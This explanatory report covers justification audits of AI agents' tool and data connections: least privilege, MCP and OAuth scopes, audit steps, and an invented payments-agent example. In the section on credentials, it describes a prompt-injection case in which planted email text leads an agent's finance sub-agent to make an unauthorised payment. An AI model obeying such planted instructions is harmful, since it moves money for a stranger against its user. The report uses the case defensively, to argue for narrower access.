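# Justification audits for AI agents: checking that every connection still has a documented purpose

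## AI agents, their connections and the principle of least privilege

A justification audit is a recurring check, often quarterly, on what an AI agent can access. For each tool, data source, credential and other agent, someone checks whether the access still serves a purpose that a named person has documented and is accountable for. If it doesn't, the organisation narrows, suspends or removes the access. The practice comes from access reviews, in which companies periodically confirm that employees still need their accounts, and from purpose limitation, a rule of data protection law. There is still little research on such audits of AI agents, and much of the evidence comes from reviews of access held by people and ordinary software.

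In this report, an AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter definition from the programmer Simon Willison, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is an executable program with a defined set of arguments. For example, a tool might write a file, query a calendar or send an email. Without tools, a model can only suggest steps for the user to carry out by hand (Granados, 2026).

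Pirch and colleagues use the running example of a request to put next week's weather forecast into a spreadsheet. The runtime, the ordinary software around the model, assembles a prompt from the request, the agent's stored memory (such as the user's location) and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a structured request to call the weather service. The runtime makes the call, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model, which then requests the spreadsheet tool. This loop continues until the model signals that the task is complete or the loop reaches its step limit.

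Agents are hard to audit because the model picks its tool calls while it runs. Many agents also load "skills", which are written descriptions of how to do a job, and marketplaces offer over a million of them. The same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. An auditor who reads an agent's configuration therefore learns what the agent could do but little about what it will do.

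### How an agent reaches other systems

A connection is any route by which an agent can read from, write to or direct something outside itself. A permission is one operation that a connection allows, such as reading a folder or approving a payment.

Many connections now run through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024. Before MCP, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom integration. Now a developer can put data or functions behind an MCP server, and any AI application that works as an MCP client can connect to it. According to the project's July 2026 release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), MCP's main development kits are downloaded close to half a billion times a month. Automated build systems download the same software repeatedly, so this figure is a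 poor guide to the number of agents, but the protocol is plainly in wide use. Tabata (2026) notes in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the trust relationships MCP creates may cross several systems and organisations.

MCP lets an agent discover tools as well as call them. An agent can therefore gain access to a new tool when somebody else adds it to a server, without any change to the agent.

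A connection usually needs a credential too. With an OAuth grant, a user or administrator approves an application's access to an account, and an authorization server issues the application a token with a stated scope, so the application never handles the password. MCP relies on OAuth as its main way of authorising agents, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft for NIST, the US standards body. But scopes are coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a scope such as "files.read" does not specify which documents the task concerns, who may receive them or when the task is over.

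A service account is an account that belongs to software instead of a person. Companies used them long before AI agents existed, but the software behind a conventional service account is a stable program that uses a predefined set of resources. An agent with the same account chooses its tools as it runs, and outside text it reads can influence those choices. Some agents hold a static API key, a secret string that grants access to anyone who presents it, so the system receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a thief with a copy.

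Often the quickest way to give an agent access is to let it use the user's credentials. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that appeared in November 2025 and spread very fast, needs the user's account credentials and local files to work on the user's behalf. Microsoft, in advice to teams that build agents, reports that they consistently fail to say clearly whether the agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or a mix of the two. The answer determines who is accountable when something goes wrong.

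Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in her inbox. The agent only needs permission to read those messages. If it uses her login, it can also read the rest of the mailbox, send mail in her name, delete messages and use whatever else the login gives access to, perhaps including the payment system.

Surapani and colleagues describe a version of this case in which one message contains text, planted by an outsider, that asks for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent (a second agent that works under its direction) but drops the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays, because nothing in the request shows that the instruction came from a stranger's email. Security researchers call such planted text prompt injection. They call the wider pattern, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none, the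 confused deputy problem. If the credential had allowed only reading, the text might still have spoiled the summary, but it could not have moved any money.

### Least privilege, from 1975 to agents

The invoice agent breaks the principle of least privilege, which is half a century old. According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), Jerome Saltzer published five design principles in 1974, drawn from his work on Multics, an early multi-user computer system. The next year, he and Schroeder expanded the article into a tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight principles. Levchenko (2017) reprints the page with that list in *Principles*, for a university course. The sixth principle, least privilege, states that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job".

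The main argument for least privilege is that it limits damage, because an accident or error can do no more harm than the privileges of the program in which it occurs allow. Least privilege also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves fewer programs to audit if somebody suspects misuse of a privilege.

Another of the eight, fail-safe defaults, is even more directly relevant to justification audits. Nobody has access until someone permits it, and a careful designer has to justify each access. Saltzer and Schroeder defend the rule on the grounds that its mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a mechanism that grants access explicitly tends to block access, which people detect quickly, whereas a mistake in one that lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Excess permissions on an agent are errors of the second kind. The invoice agent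 writes its summaries equally well whether or not it can also approve payments, so its daily work won't reveal the extra permission and somebody has to look for it.

Applying least privilege requires somebody to say what the job is, which is easy enough for a payroll program but may not be for an agent. Booth and colleagues ask readers how to establish least privilege for an agent when its required actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST has since released a summary of the comments it received, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page still invites more. People value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to grant a broad set of tools and credentials at the start, since a narrow set may stop the agent at the first step that nobody foresaw.

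In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026), the Australian Cyber Security Centre, New Zealand's NCSC and their partner agencies tell organisations never to grant agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Within those limits, an owner still has to decide how much access a particular agent should have.

Surapani and colleagues make that decision more tractable by splitting least privilege into five levels, which the invoice agent can illustrate.

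- Tool inventory: which tools the model can see. The invoice agent needs a tool for reading mail, and the payment tool should not be on its list.
- Invocation: whether the current step requires the selected tool. Once the agent has the invoices, it has no reason to reopen the mailbox while it writes the summary.
- Arguments: the object, recipient, query, path or amount in the call. A search for last month's supplier invoices is within the task, and a search for "salary" is not.
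- Data: how much of a tool's output goes back to the model. The mail tool could strip out bank account numbers before the model receives the text.
- Delegation: what a sub-agent receives. A sub-agent that adds up the totals needs the figures and no access to mail at all.

A periodic audit can do more at some of these levels than at others. The tool inventory and any written rules on arguments, redaction and delegation stay in place between tasks, so a person can inspect them every three months. Whether a particular call is necessary depends on what the agent is doing at that moment, and only software that checks each call can decide in time to stop it. The new version of MCP makes such checks easier. Web requests to an MCP server must now carry the names of the method and the tool in their headers, so a gateway between agent and server can allow or refuse a call without parsing its contents.

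Applying least privilege perfectly to each tool still leaves a gap, because permissions combine. Microsoft warns about the agent that can reach a team's mail, documents, support tickets and source code. Together, these connections let the agent link data from all four and act in ways that nobody approved. An auditor who checks each connection separately will miss the problem, because each seems harmless alone. Surapani and colleagues compare this combined risk to an old problem in databases, where a series of individually harmless queries can expose a protected fact, though they concede that database defences do not carry over directly.

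### Privilege creep and the missing personnel record

An agent's access also grows through privilege creep, the gradual build-up of access beyond what its current role needs. In Microsoft's example, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because that is quick and the work looks read-only. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Instead of redesigning the role, the team grants broader access than it intended. The example is a vendor's composite scenario and includes no figures, but no step in it requires unusual carelessness.

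Companies have long had the same problem with their own staff. An employee who moves from accounts to sales gains the access that sales requires and keeps the old access unless somebody removes it. The usual safeguard is that the personnel department records each hiring, change of job and departure, and the record prompts someone to add or remove access. The access review, also called recertification, is a second safeguard. At set intervals, a manager receives a list of what each subordinate can access and confirms or withdraws each item. The manager can do this because she knows what work each subordinate does.

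None of those events happens to an agent. A developer can copy an agent, including its credentials, to start a second project, or a team can repurpose one by rewriting its instructions. When a project ends, its agent may stay switched on because nobody is responsible for switching it off. SC Media, a trade publication, gives the example of an agent deployed for a three-month data migration. The agent can keep its database access indefinitely if the process for removing access starts only when a person leaves the organization.

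Surapani and colleagues consider revoking an agent's access harder than offboarding an employee. They think revocation should follow the completion of a task, the removal of a tool, a change of prompt or model, a leaked credential or an abnormal pattern of calls. A change in the available tools should also prompt fresh approval, because an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without anyone deploying new code. The difficulty is that an organisation learns of most of these events only if it has built something to detect them. The periodic review, which for employees catches what the personnel events missed, may therefore be the first time anyone asks whether an agent still needs its access.

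The question is also harder for a reviewer to answer. According to SC Media, access reviews often ask managers about agent permissions that they never requested and do not understand. Security staff can assess how wide the access is but not whether the business needs it, while the business sponsor can judge the need but not the breadth of access. No reviewer can assess an agent that is missing from the list. Surapani and colleagues call unregistered agents shadow agents, and warn that heavyweight governance drives people to create more of them. An audit that takes too much effort could therefore leave more agents unaudited.

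Organizations can reduce the unneeded access a review has to find by replacing standing access, which remains until someone removes it, with task-scoped access, which ends with the task. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a stable identity with a minimal baseline role, and granting extra privileges only for the duration of the workflow that needs them. It adds that temporary access without an expiry mechanism becomes permanent in practice.

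### What purpose limitation adds

The second source of the justification audit is data protection law. Article 5 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars further processing that is incompatible with them. The rule concerns personal data and predates AI agents, but the same idea applies to any connection. Access must have a stated reason as well as being limited.

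An agent's access can be narrow and still lack a current purpose. For example, an agent may have read access to a single folder only because a developer needed it for a test in March. Least privilege should also rule out this access, since the finished test is not part of the agent's job, but nobody can judge the least access the job requires unless somebody has recorded what the job is. A stated purpose also limits how an agent may use the data it can access. The invoice agent may need every message it reads, but using those messages to build profiles of the suppliers' staff would still fall outside the purpose for which it was given access.

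Present technology cannot enforce much of this automatically. Surapani and colleagues find no widely adopted vocabulary for expressing a human-approved purpose in a form that the system receiving a request could check. The access controls of the large cloud providers can restrict which categories of tool an agent may invoke, but the agent's credential does not encode which task justifies the call. For now, the purpose has to be recorded in a document that people read. Microsoft asks that each agent have a named human owner and a statement of "what it is allowed to do and why". A justification record applies the same requirement to each connection, listing its purpose, permitted operations, owner, approval date and an expiry date on which someone must act.

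## How a justification audit is carried out

A justification audit has seven steps. The auditor lists every agent and connection, matches each connection to its justification record, gathers usage evidence, questions the owner, decides what to do, acts on the decision and keeps the proof.

Two published sets of instructions cover most of these steps. *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* is part of the Agentic AI Lens, a collection of advice on AI agents from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. *Control 1.2* is a much longer testing playbook from an open framework for US financial firms that run agents in Microsoft's cloud, though it is not official Microsoft guidance. Both are good evidence of how practitioners think an audit should run, but neither reports the results of an audit that followed it, so they don't show how well one works.

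### The justification record

An auditor can check a connection's purpose only if someone has recorded it. The Center for Internet Security already asks organisations to keep an inventory of service accounts that lists each account's department owner, review date and purpose. At least once a quarter, the organisation must check that it has authorised every active account. In its *AI Identity Security Compliance Checklist* (2026), Okta, which sells identity software, asks for a unique identifier, an owner and a documented purpose for each AI agent.

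A justification record needs more detail than those entries because it describes one connection rather than a whole account or agent. Here is a record for an invented payments agent, which reads suppliers' invoices and drafts payments for an accountant to approve.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and connection | Payments agent, invoice mailbox |
| Purpose | Reads invoices from mailbox X to draft payments |
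| Resource and data | Mailbox X only, messages and attachments |
| Permitted operations | Search and read |
| Credential | The agent's own identity, which no other agent shares |
| Owner and backup | J. Moreau, accounts payable; P. Hahn |
| Approval | S. Iyer, finance systems, 6 July 2026 |
| Expected use | Every working day |
| Expiry | 5 October 2026 |

The separate entries for resource, data and operations follow Microsoft's advice to limit an agent's access by all three. *Control 1.2* requires riskier agents to have a backup owner, who must be a different person with an active account. The entry for expected use is less common, but it can explain later gaps in activity. If a tax connection is marked "January only", for example, empty logs in October are expected.

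An expiry date applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default to time, because access ends unless someone acts to keep it. In Entra, Microsoft's identity system, an administrator can give an agent access with an end date. According to Microsoft, the agent's sponsor receives a warning as the date approaches and can request an extension, which may go back to the approvers. If the sponsor does nothing, the access ends. Microsoft's *Create Access Packages for Agent Resource Assignments* describes the effect as "periodic re-justification".

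The purpose must be specific enough that an auditor could find it false. For example, "Reads invoices from mailbox X to draft payments" identifies the mailbox, the operation and the result. An auditor would find a mismatch if the connection also let the agent send mail, or if the agent had drafted no payments since spring. "Supports finance" rules out almost nothing, because it would fit access to the payroll or the bank account.

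A register full of such phrases can still score well, because CIS's assessment method gives the purpose field a 1 if it exists and a 0 if it doesn't. "Supports finance" therefore earns the same 1 as the sentence about mailbox X. Microsoft advises teams to build an agent's roles around the smallest meaningful units of work, such as "Create a draft ticket". This helps because a purpose that narrow is hard to state vaguely.

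Ordinary software development doesn't produce these records on its own. According to *Control 2.26*, guidance on agent identities in Microsoft's cloud, a team can build, test and release an agent without anyone governing the identity it runs under.

### Listing agents and connections

*Control 1.2* builds the list of agents from live systems because the register omits any agent that nobody registered. The auditor exports a list from every system that can host an agent or give it an identity, combines the lists and corrects the register to match. In Microsoft's cloud this takes eight or nine exports, which cover registered applications, agent identities, agents that staff have built in Copilot Studio (Microsoft's tool for making them), MCP servers and recent entries in the audit log. For service accounts, CIS similarly has the assessor find every current account through the systems that manage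 logins and compare the result with the inventory.

An export made too soon may leave out recent changes, because one of Microsoft's inventories refreshes about every 15 minutes and entries can take up to 24 hours to reach the audit log. Under *Control 1.2*, the auditor waits at least 20 minutes after the last recorded change, then freezes the exports for the rest of the audit. To confirm that nobody has altered the files, the auditor computes a hash of them at the start and end of the audit. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if the contents change.

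The auditor next traces each agent to an identity, either its own or that of a connector it uses. An agent with neither is a shadow agent, and the audit stops until someone has opened a ticket with a deadline and recorded an action such as quarantine. *Control 1.2* treats a shadow agent as worse than a visible misconfiguration because every later check, from ownership to permissions, starts from an identity.

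Counting identities can also leave agents off the list. In Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, all unpublished agents in a project share one identity, so an auditor may count five agents as one. For each MCP server, the list should include the server's name and the tools it currently offers, because new tools can appear at any time.

Even a careful list covers only the systems the auditor searched, and *Control 1.2* states that a clean audit doesn't prove there are no agents elsewhere. An agent that runs on an employee's laptop and uses the employee's own login could easily be missing from all nine exports.

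### Matching each connection to its record

With the list complete, the auditor looks for each connection's record and applies five tests:

1. Somebody has recorded a purpose for the connection.
2. The purpose is still current.
3. The agent needs the connection to serve that purpose.
4. The permissions are no wider than the purpose requires.
5. An owner who is still with the organisation vouches for the connection.

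Software can do part of this work. It can find a connection with no record at all, and it can compare the permissions that an agent holds with those that somebody approved. *Control 1.2* does this by subtraction. Suppose the payments agent's record allows it to draft payments, while the payment system lets it draft and approve them:

{draft, approve} − {draft} = {approve}

The remainder is excess permission, and the auditor must remove it or find a documented reason for it. The subtraction shows only whether the permissions match the approval, and *Control 1.2* acknowledges that matching permissions may still exceed what the work requires. If S. Iyer had carelessly approved both operations in July, the remainder would be empty and the agent could keep approving payments.

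The auditor also compares the current permissions with the list saved at the previous audit and marks every change. Each change should have its own approval on file. When an approval is missing, the auditor uses the log to find out who made the change and whether that person had authority to make it. If the person did not, *Control 1.2* calls for removing the permission and opening a security incident. AWS recommends automatic alerts whenever somebody modifies an agent's permissions, because an unauthorised change might otherwise last for weeks before an audit finds it.

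The comparison also reveals orphaned grants, which are consents left behind when an application or user is deleted. According to *Control 1.2*, these grants can take effect again if somebody recreates the application under the same identifier.

Software can also do part of the ownership test, since the staff directory shows whether the owner's account is still active. *Control 1.2* gives an organisation 30 days to replace the departed owner of a low-risk agent and five business days for an agent in the highest risk group. Microsoft's Entra automatically passes sponsorship to the departing sponsor's manager. Nobody has vouched for the agent at that point, and the manager may never have heard of it, so an auditor should ask the manager about it.

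The remaining tests are whether the purpose is current and whether the agent needs this connection to serve it. Both require evidence about the connection's use, followed by a conversation.

### Gathering usage evidence

Usage evidence shows which permissions an agent has used, and when. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), IAM Access Analyzer identifies access that an agent has not used, drawing on CloudTrail, the log of activity in a customer's account. For a formal review, AWS tells the auditor to combine the two and identify every permission the agent did not use in the period. The argument is that this replaces guesswork about what an agent needs with data.

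The accuracy of the data depends on the log. Microsoft says each entry should include the agent's identity, the role it used, the resource, the action, the time and any user on whose behalf it acted. A log that holds only the model's replies is useless for an audit, because what an agent wrote about its work may differ from the calls it made. If five agents in a project share one identity, the log may show that one of them read the customer database but not which one.

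Logs also have to go back far enough. An auditor with 90 days of history can't distinguish a connection that an agent uses once a year from one it has never used. AWS recommends long-term retention, and annual tasks require more than a year of logs.

Usage evidence can point to access that the agent may not need. It can also reveal activity that nobody approved, and the busiest connection on the list may have no record.

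### Questioning the owner

The auditor needs to find the right person to ask. Microsoft divides responsibility for an agent between technical "owners", who set it up and manage its credentials, and business "sponsors", who answer for its purpose and decide whether to keep it. Every agent identity must have at least one sponsor. The sponsor is the person to ask about purpose, and is the closer match to the owner in a justification record. A technical owner is more likely to know what would break if the access were removed.

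"Does the agent still need this?" is a weak question, because "yes" is an easy answer that nobody can check. Better questions ask for something specific:

- What did the agent produce with this connection since the last audit?
- What work would stop if we switched it off tomorrow?
- When will the agent next need it?
- Would read access, or a single folder, be enough?
- Has the agent's job changed since the approval?

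An agent can combine its permissions, so the audit also considers its connections as a whole. The owner should be able to describe the worst thing the agent could do using all of them.

*Control 1.2* is technically thorough, but at this step it requires only a signed statement from the sponsor that the agents under review are still justified by business need and that someone has approved any material change in their connections, permissions or purpose. In the playbook's sample file, one sponsor signs for 184 agents. The signature makes the sponsor accountable, but someone who signs for that many agents at once has probably not thought about which folders each one can read.

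### Deciding and acting

The auditor can keep a connection, narrow it, suspend it or remove it. A connection that passes all five tests stays, with a new expiry date. If a connection has more permissions than it needs, the auditor removes the extra ones. If the purpose has ended, or the agent can do the job without the connection, the auditor removes the connection. The auditor suspends a connection in doubtful cases, such as when nobody has documented it but somebody may need it, or when its owner has left. Suspension cuts off access but keeps the settings, so restoring the connection takes minutes. The organisation also needs a rule for when an owner doesn't answer. In Entra, the access lapses on its end date.

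Restoring access should be harder than suspending it. In Microsoft's design for whole agents, a sponsor can disable an agent, but only an owner or an administrator can enable it again, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an online tracker of changes in Microsoft's documentation.

*Control 1.2* separates finding a problem from fixing it. The software that runs the checks must not have write permissions, and a named operator makes each change under the organisation's normal change procedure. To remove an excess permission, the operator confirms that it still exists, obtains the sponsor's agreement, revokes it and logs the revocation. The operator then runs the test again, because an agent may still hold a valid token after someone edits its role. Microsoft recommends having a shutdown mechanism that invalidates credentials and tokens, and practising its use regularly.

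The playbook's list of permissions for the auditing software is not quite consistent with its own rule. It includes AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All, with a note that the software should use it only for reading, but the note doesn't prevent the account from writing. If the payments agent had write access on the same terms, its auditor would be right to narrow it. The auditing account's access should be restricted at least as much, because it can inspect every agent in the company.

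### Keeping the proof

AWS asks for timestamped findings and remedies, and a sign-off for each review. *Control 1.2* asks for signatures from three people. The sponsor confirms that the agents are still justified, the technical owner confirms that the tests ran as documented, and a compliance officer accepts the remaining gaps or a dated plan to close them.

The playbook also links each audit to the one before. The auditor computes a hash for every file of evidence and lists the hashes in a manifest. The auditor then joins the hash of the previous manifest, the hash of the current one and the audit's identifier, and hashes the result:

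chain hash = SHA-256(previous manifest hash ‖ current manifest hash ‖ audit identifier)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the double bar means the strings are joined end to end. Altering an old piece of evidence changes its hash, which changes the manifest and breaks the link with the next audit. An insider could recompute the whole chain, so the scheme also depends on the signatures and on storage that can't be overwritten.

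These measures protect the evidence from later tampering, but they don't improve the quality of the answers. If an owner claimed in July, without checking, that the agent still needed the shared drive, the chain will preserve that claim unchanged.

### Why the audit needs both software and people

AWS holds that automated analysis and human review are both necessary. Software can scan every agent's role in every account every day, which no team of people could do across hundreds of roles. But software lacks the context needed to determine whether an unused permission is for work that starts next month, whether somebody expected last week's change, or whether the agent's access still suits the work it does for the business.

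According to AWS, automation used alone produces findings that nobody acts on, while manual reviews used alone happen too rarely to catch changes in time. This is a plausible account of two common failures, though AWS offers no data for it. AWS recommends checking the automated findings weekly, starting with the most severe, and holding a formal review less often, in which people consider the findings alongside the logs and sign the result.

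AWS sets the longer interval by risk. Agents need frequent review if they have broad permissions, can change things through their tools, or can write to production data. Agents that only provide information can be reviewed less often. AWS gives no number of days for either group, but it considers reviewing only once a year a mistake. It also lists using a single interval for every agent as a mistake, because the most dangerous agents then get the same scrutiny as the least dangerous.

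*Control 1.2* sorts agents into three zones and requires permission checks quarterly in Zone 1 and monthly in Zones 2 and 3. Searches for unregistered agents run quarterly in Zone 1, monthly in Zone 2 and weekly in Zone 3. If an area of the audit fails twice in a row, it moves to the schedule of the next zone up until it has passed twice. Sponsors confirm their agents' business purpose less often, once a year in Zone 1 and quarterly in Zones 2 and 3. This is a sensible use of people's time if the purpose changes slowly, but not if an agent's job changes every month. Microsoft covers such agents by also requiring fresh approval whenever a workflow changes materially.

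### Software that drafts the decision

Software can also recommend the decision as well as gather the evidence. Microsoft tried this for staff access reviews in a public preview of its Access Review Agent. After customer feedback, it decided not to turn the preview into a finished product and set March 27, 2026 as the date for removing it. The design still shows what information such a tool could and couldn't access.

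Every 24 hours the Access Review Agent looked for open reviews that an administrator had marked for it. For each decision, fixed scoring rules turned several signals into a recommendation to approve or deny. A language model then wrote a short justification for the recommendation and answered the reviewer's questions in a chat window. The reviewer made the final decision.

The scoring rules drew on seven signals:

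- whether the user had signed in
- how closely the user was affiliated with others who had the same access
- whether the account was enabled
- whether the user's employment had ended
- whether the user had changed jobs within the past 30 days
- what reviewers had decided in earlier rounds
- for some kinds of access, the history of requests and approvals

These signals describe a person's account and history, but not what the access is for, unless someone gave a reason in the original request. They also don't show whether the user had used a particular permission, because sign-in data is too coarse for that. An AI agent has no personnel record, so a tool built on these signals would have had little information about it. Earlier decisions are also a doubtful guide, because a careless approval in one round could have contributed to a recommendation to approve in the next.

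The tool also left out roles in Entra and roles over Azure resources, although an AI agent can hold Entra roles. It handled at most 35 decisions per review, but five agents with eight connections each would require 40. Microsoft's description gives no figures on how often the recommendations were right, so the end of the preview is weak evidence about whether the idea could work with better signals.

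For AI agents, Microsoft's products rely on simpler triggers. In March, answering customers' questions about Agent 365, its product for managing agents, Microsoft (2026) described rules that detect an agent with no recent activity or no owner, then notify someone, flag the agent for review, or disable or delete it. In May, Microsoft (2026) acknowledged that organisations still reviewed agents manually at regular intervals. Preview policies since documented in *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* can require periodic reconfirmation and a minimum number of sponsors. Reconfirmation establishes that somebody still claims the agent, but a justification audit must also check each of its connections.

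### A worked example

The payments agent, an invented example, shows how an auditor makes these decisions. In early October 2026, the auditor lists the agent's eight connections, finds any existing records for them, and reads the logs since the July audit.

| Connection | Recorded purpose | Use since July | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice mailbox | Read invoices to draft payments | Daily | Keep |
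| Purchase orders | Check invoices against orders | Daily | Keep |
| Payment system | Draft payments for an accountant to approve | Many drafts, no approvals | Narrow: remove the power to approve |
| Shared drive | Read suppliers' contracts in one folder | Weekly, in several folders | Narrow to the contracts folder |
| Old supplier database | Copy supplier details to the new system | None | Remove |
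| Tax interface | File suppliers' annual tax forms in January | None | Suspend until January |
| Web search | None | Daily | Suspend until someone records and approves a purpose |
| Reporting agent | Send monthly payment totals | Monthly | Suspend until the reporting agent has an owner |

The agent's connections to the mailbox and the purchase orders pass every test. Its connection to the payment system fails on breadth because it lets the agent approve payments, which the agent has never done. The agent also reads invoices from strangers, and a malicious instruction in one of them could make it approve a payment. If the agent can only draft payments, the accountant still has to approve them.

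The agent's access to the shared drive is also too broad. The record lists one folder, and Moreau confirms that one is enough, so the agent loses access to the rest. The agent has opened files in several folders, probably because its searches happened to match them, so an auditor who narrowed access to whatever it had used would leave all those folders open.

Nobody ever withdrew approval for the old supplier database, so checking the granted permissions against the approved ones finds no excess. But Moreau knows that the migration finished in June, so the connection no longer has a purpose and the auditor removes it.

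The tax interface also has no logged use since July, but the agent will need it in January. Removing it would mean setting it up again just as the filing deadline approaches. Suspending it keeps the settings but blocks access for the three months before January, when access would add risk without being useful. The auditor records who will restore it and on what date, so that it isn't forgotten.

Web search is the hardest case. The agent uses it every day, and Moreau explains that this is to check suppliers' addresses. That may be a good reason, but nobody has approved it, and web search exposes the agent to text that anybody can write. If it is suspended, a clerk will have to check the addresses by hand until someone approves a purpose. One could argue for leaving it on for a week while approval is pending, but the same argument applies to every undocumented connection that somebody finds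 useful, and an organisation that always accepts it will end up documenting access after the fact.

The link to the reporting agent has a clear purpose and is used regularly. Moreau can confirm that she wants the totals sent, but she can't answer for what the reporting agent does with them, and that agent's owner left in August. The auditor suspends the link until the agent has a new owner who understands it, so the monthly report goes out late.

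### Use and need

Usage alone does not show whether a connection is justified, since an agent may need a connection it has not used or use one it has no good reason to have. A rule that kept whatever the payments agent had used and removed the rest would have agreed with the auditor on four of the eight connections: the mailbox, the purchase orders, the payment system and the old database. It would have wrongly removed the tax interface, left the extra folders open, and kept both web search and the link to the reporting agent. The example is invented, so the proportion means nothing, but the rule makes both kinds of mistake, and better logs would not correct them.

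Many organisations nevertheless use inactivity as a proxy for lack of need, because software can measure it. CIS tells them to delete or disable accounts after 45 days without activity. Microsoft's preview policy for agents notifies the owner after 60 days, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. Under this policy, an agent that works only in January would be disabled around the start of May. It wouldn't be deleted until the following spring, so the owner would have another January to notice that it had stopped working.

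These rules suit abandoned accounts and agents, which may otherwise keep access that nobody remembers. They are much less useful for single connections, because they measure the activity of the whole account. The payments agent works every day, so it would never trigger either rule, no matter how long its connection to the old supplier database went unused.

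## Who requires such audits and how their findings are enforced

No widely used law or standard appears to require a company to re-justify an AI agent's connections every quarter. Several require a similar review for accounts in general, and a company can enforce its own audit even if no law requires it. Internal enforcement matters more from day to day because an outside auditor may come only once a year, and an agent can use an unneeded connection at any time.

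Once an administrator sets them up, expiry dates, automatic removal and gateways work even if an agent's owner ignores every email. Removal deadlines, exceptions and independent reviewers depend on people doing what is required of them.

### Expiry dates and silent owners

When the system enforces the expiry date in a justification record, the date takes effect even if nobody is paying attention. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards for US federal agencies, includes a similar safeguard for temporary accounts, which the system removes or disables after a set period "rather than at the convenience of the system administrator".

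The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) sets out eight basic defences and the levels at which an organisation can meet them. According to Virtuelle Group's *Key Takeaways*, a November 2023 update requires organisations to disable privileged access to data repositories after 12 months unless somebody revalidates it. Virtuelle, an Australian IT firm, finds this step missing in almost every organisation it assesses, though it has an interest in finding gaps.

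Expiry only covers access that somebody granted with an end date. In Entra, an administrator can bypass the access packages that expire and grant an agent a permission directly. Microsoft warns that direct grants have no built-in expiry, no approver and no review schedule. An administrator can therefore give the payments agent permanent access, so an auditor should search for direct grants specifically.

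Expiry sometimes cuts off access that people need. Suppose a company has 40 agents with eight connections each, and every connection expires quarterly. Owners then have 320 renewals to make each quarter. If they miss 2% of the ones that matter, about six working connections fail every three months. If the payments agent loses its mailbox connection, payments are late until Moreau or her backup renews it, which is annoying but survivable. A lapse in an agent that watches for fraud could do far more damage.

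NIST exempts some rarely used accounts, such as those for logging in when the network is down, from automatic disabling. A company could likewise exempt a few critical agents and have a person decide each time whether to disable them. It should keep the list short, since most owners will think their own agent is critical.

The same default can apply when an auditor questions an owner. The owner receives a list of connections and a deadline, and the system suspends any connection the owner hasn't vouched for by then. The important setting is how the software treats a missing reply. If it counts as approval, connections whose owner has left the company are approved automatically. Treating it as refusal avoids this, but an owner on sick leave may return to a broken agent, which is the best argument for having a backup owner.

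Both mechanisms require somebody to act, but neither ensures a good decision. An owner can defeat them by renewing everything without reading it.

### Deadlines for removal

Once an organisation decides to remove a connection, somebody has to carry out the removal, and regulators tend to leave the timing vague. European Union technical standards (2024) require financial firms to withdraw access "without undue delay" once it is no longer necessary. New York's rules require financial companies to end access "promptly" after someone leaves. An organisation needs a deadline in days, so that it can check whether removals happen on time.

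Even then, a busy operator may not act on a deadline. Enforcement is much stronger if the system automatically suspends the connection on the due date. Suspension can also reveal an undocumented dependency. If another team's report fails the next morning, the company learns that the report depends on the connection and can quickly restore it.

Suspending a whole agent carries its own risk. Microsoft explains that a disabled agent cannot obtain new access tokens, but its role assignments, group memberships and OAuth grants stay in the directory. If an administrator re-enables the agent by mistake, or an attacker with write access to the directory does so, the agent regains every permission without new approval. A company that always suspends agents and never deletes them accumulates dormant permissions over several audits.

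A suspended connection therefore needs a deadline too, by which a named person either restores it or deletes it.

### Exceptions with an end date

An audit may find access that breaks the rules but that the organisation cannot remove immediately. The Australian Signals Directorate gives an example from ordinary IT: a company found a low-risk Windows server that it could not patch. The company planned to retire the server within two months, named a person to own the risk and added compensating controls in the meantime. The assessor accepted the exception without marking the company down. The exception would not have met the requirements if those controls had not been strong.

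The payments agent's web search could go through the same process. The auditor could allow a two-week exception instead of suspending the search. During that time, the agent could search only a few business directories, the company would log every query, and someone would be responsible for the risk. The connection would end on the last day unless it had an approved purpose.

An exception is the least disruptive enforcement mechanism when the access turns out to be necessary, because the work continues, but so does the risk. The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) expects organisations to review both exceptions and their compensating controls regularly. If nobody reviews an exception and the system doesn't enforce its end date, it amounts to documented standing access.

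*Control 1.2* normally requires three different people to sign the audit. One person may sign in two roles only for the lowest-risk agents, under a temporary exception with a co-signed expiry date. The next audit must review the return to three signers.

### Reviewers who did not build the agent

The team that built an agent has reasons to keep the agent's access. Removing a connection might break something that the team would then have to repair, and the team gets no credit if the removal prevents an attack.

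New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Definitions* describes an independent audit under the state's financial rules as one by auditors who are free to make decisions without influence from the company or its owners, managers or employees. The auditors may be internal or external, so a company can use its own staff if they have that freedom.

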